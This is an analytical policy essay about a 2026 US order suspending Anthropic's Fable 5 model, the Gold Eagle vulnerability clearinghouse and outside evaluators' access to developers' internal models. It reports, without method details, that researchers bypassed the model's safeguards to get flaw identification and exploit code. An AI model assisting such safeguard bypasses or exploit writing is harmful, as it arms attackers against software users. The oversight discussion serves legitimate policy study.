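Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic repeated the test with other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code.

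If those tests are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had good reason to play the problem down, but the government offered no public evidence to check them against. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The most likely basis was a power to tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but never before on this scale.

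The secrecy also led some people to wonder whether the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Officials may have had a sound technical reason, but outsiders could not tell whether they were acting on one or on a grudge.

The restrictions ended in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, in a letter of 26 June, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it claims stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

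Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. So in practice, the company had needed permission to sell its model, despite the June order's disclaimer. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

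The episode gives Ball's prediction mixed support. Officials used a power in a way that nobody had expected, and they cut off defenders along with everyone else. Axios mentions allied countries whose cyber capabilities suffered. But the government gave the models back after 18 days rather than hoarding them. The episode is better evidence that a government acts poorly when it has no agreed procedure. The VEP would at least have included the Department of Homeland Security, which could have argued for the defenders who were about to lose their tools.

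Anthropic had closer ties to the government afterwards. It promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for government research. It also started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of bypasses. They would score each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If officials had had such a scale in June, they could have used it to assess whether Amazon's discovery was serious before they acted.

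Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as Congress sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. A large company can afford to comply with such a law more easily than a small rival, so the position isn't purely selfless. Still, one of the companies with the most to lose accepts public authority in principle.

Forrest points out that any power to recall a model after its release is limited. The government could shut down Fable 5 because it ran on machines that Anthropic controlled or could have switched off. If Anthropic had published the weights, an order to withdraw them would have achieved very little.

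### Gold Eagle and its critics

The June order also created the clearinghouse for software flaws that became Gold Eagle. The Treasury was to set it up in consultation with the NSA director and others. When Gold Eagle launched in July, the White House (2026) said it was already receiving and ranking flaws, but named no participating companies and gave no figures.

The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive asked specialists about it a month later. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw "no need for the government to step in" and would rather rebuild CISA. Congress had given CISA much of this job before the administration cut its staff. Katie Moussouris, who had also questioned how the VEP judges risk, thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked reports and removed duplicates before anything reached maintainers. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thought checking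 reports was less useful than telling people about a flaw and how to respond, because organisations had already become better at separating real flaws from false ones. Some of these critics sell competing services, and Chainguard runs its own coordination project, but their objections differ too much for commercial interest to explain them all.

Moussouris doubted that Gold Eagle could prevent duplicate searches, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She also thought the Treasury lacked the trust that CISA and Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre have built with researchers and software makers over decades. That centre runs the system that receives the reports, and in her view it has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months.

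Other practitioners thought the government was working on the wrong problem. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who points out that federal agencies already miss deadlines for fixing some of the more than 1,600 flaws that CISA lists as under attack. Better coordination doesn't supply the engineers to do the repairs. A post by Luta Security, Moussouris's company, suggests that governments could change the incentives instead, by making commercial software makers liable for flaws and requiring them to spend a share of their profits on maintaining the open-source code they use.

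The most serious criticism is that Gold Eagle collects unpatched flaws in one place. Moussouris asks why a hacker would break into a thousand projects and companies when one database holds everything. A stockpile carries this risk even when its purpose is to get the flaws fixed, and the risk grows the longer reports wait for an analyst. The order commits the clearinghouse to fixing flaws but contains no rule against an agency using a reported flaw before it is fixed. A company deciding whether to take part would reasonably want such a rule, and someone outside the agencies to check that the agencies follow it.

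### Models that only their developers use

State laws have gone further than the federal government in requiring reports on internal models. California's SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but a model that has quietly become very good at hacking isn't an incident. The European Union's code of practice doesn't specify what a developer must reveal about internal use.

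A developer can therefore follow all of these rules and still leave officials with a poor idea of what its best internal model can do. California's summaries also cover only the assessments a company has made, so they leave out any capability it never tested for. Ball still considers the California and New York laws much better than the informal federal arrangements of early 2026, because companies at least know what the laws require.

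Some developers have begun giving outsiders access voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

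In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The agreed questions restrict their work, because the capability that matters may be one nobody thought to include.

These arrangements partly solve the problem that outsiders can't judge what is hidden from them. METR's staff can look at an internal model and tell the public whether they believe the company's account of it. But readers still have to trust METR, because they can't check its conclusions against the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's October assessment.

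The comparison with bank examiners also makes METR's position look stronger than it is. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because the law requires their presence and the government pays them. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies invited it, and a developer with something to hide can choose not to invite anyone.
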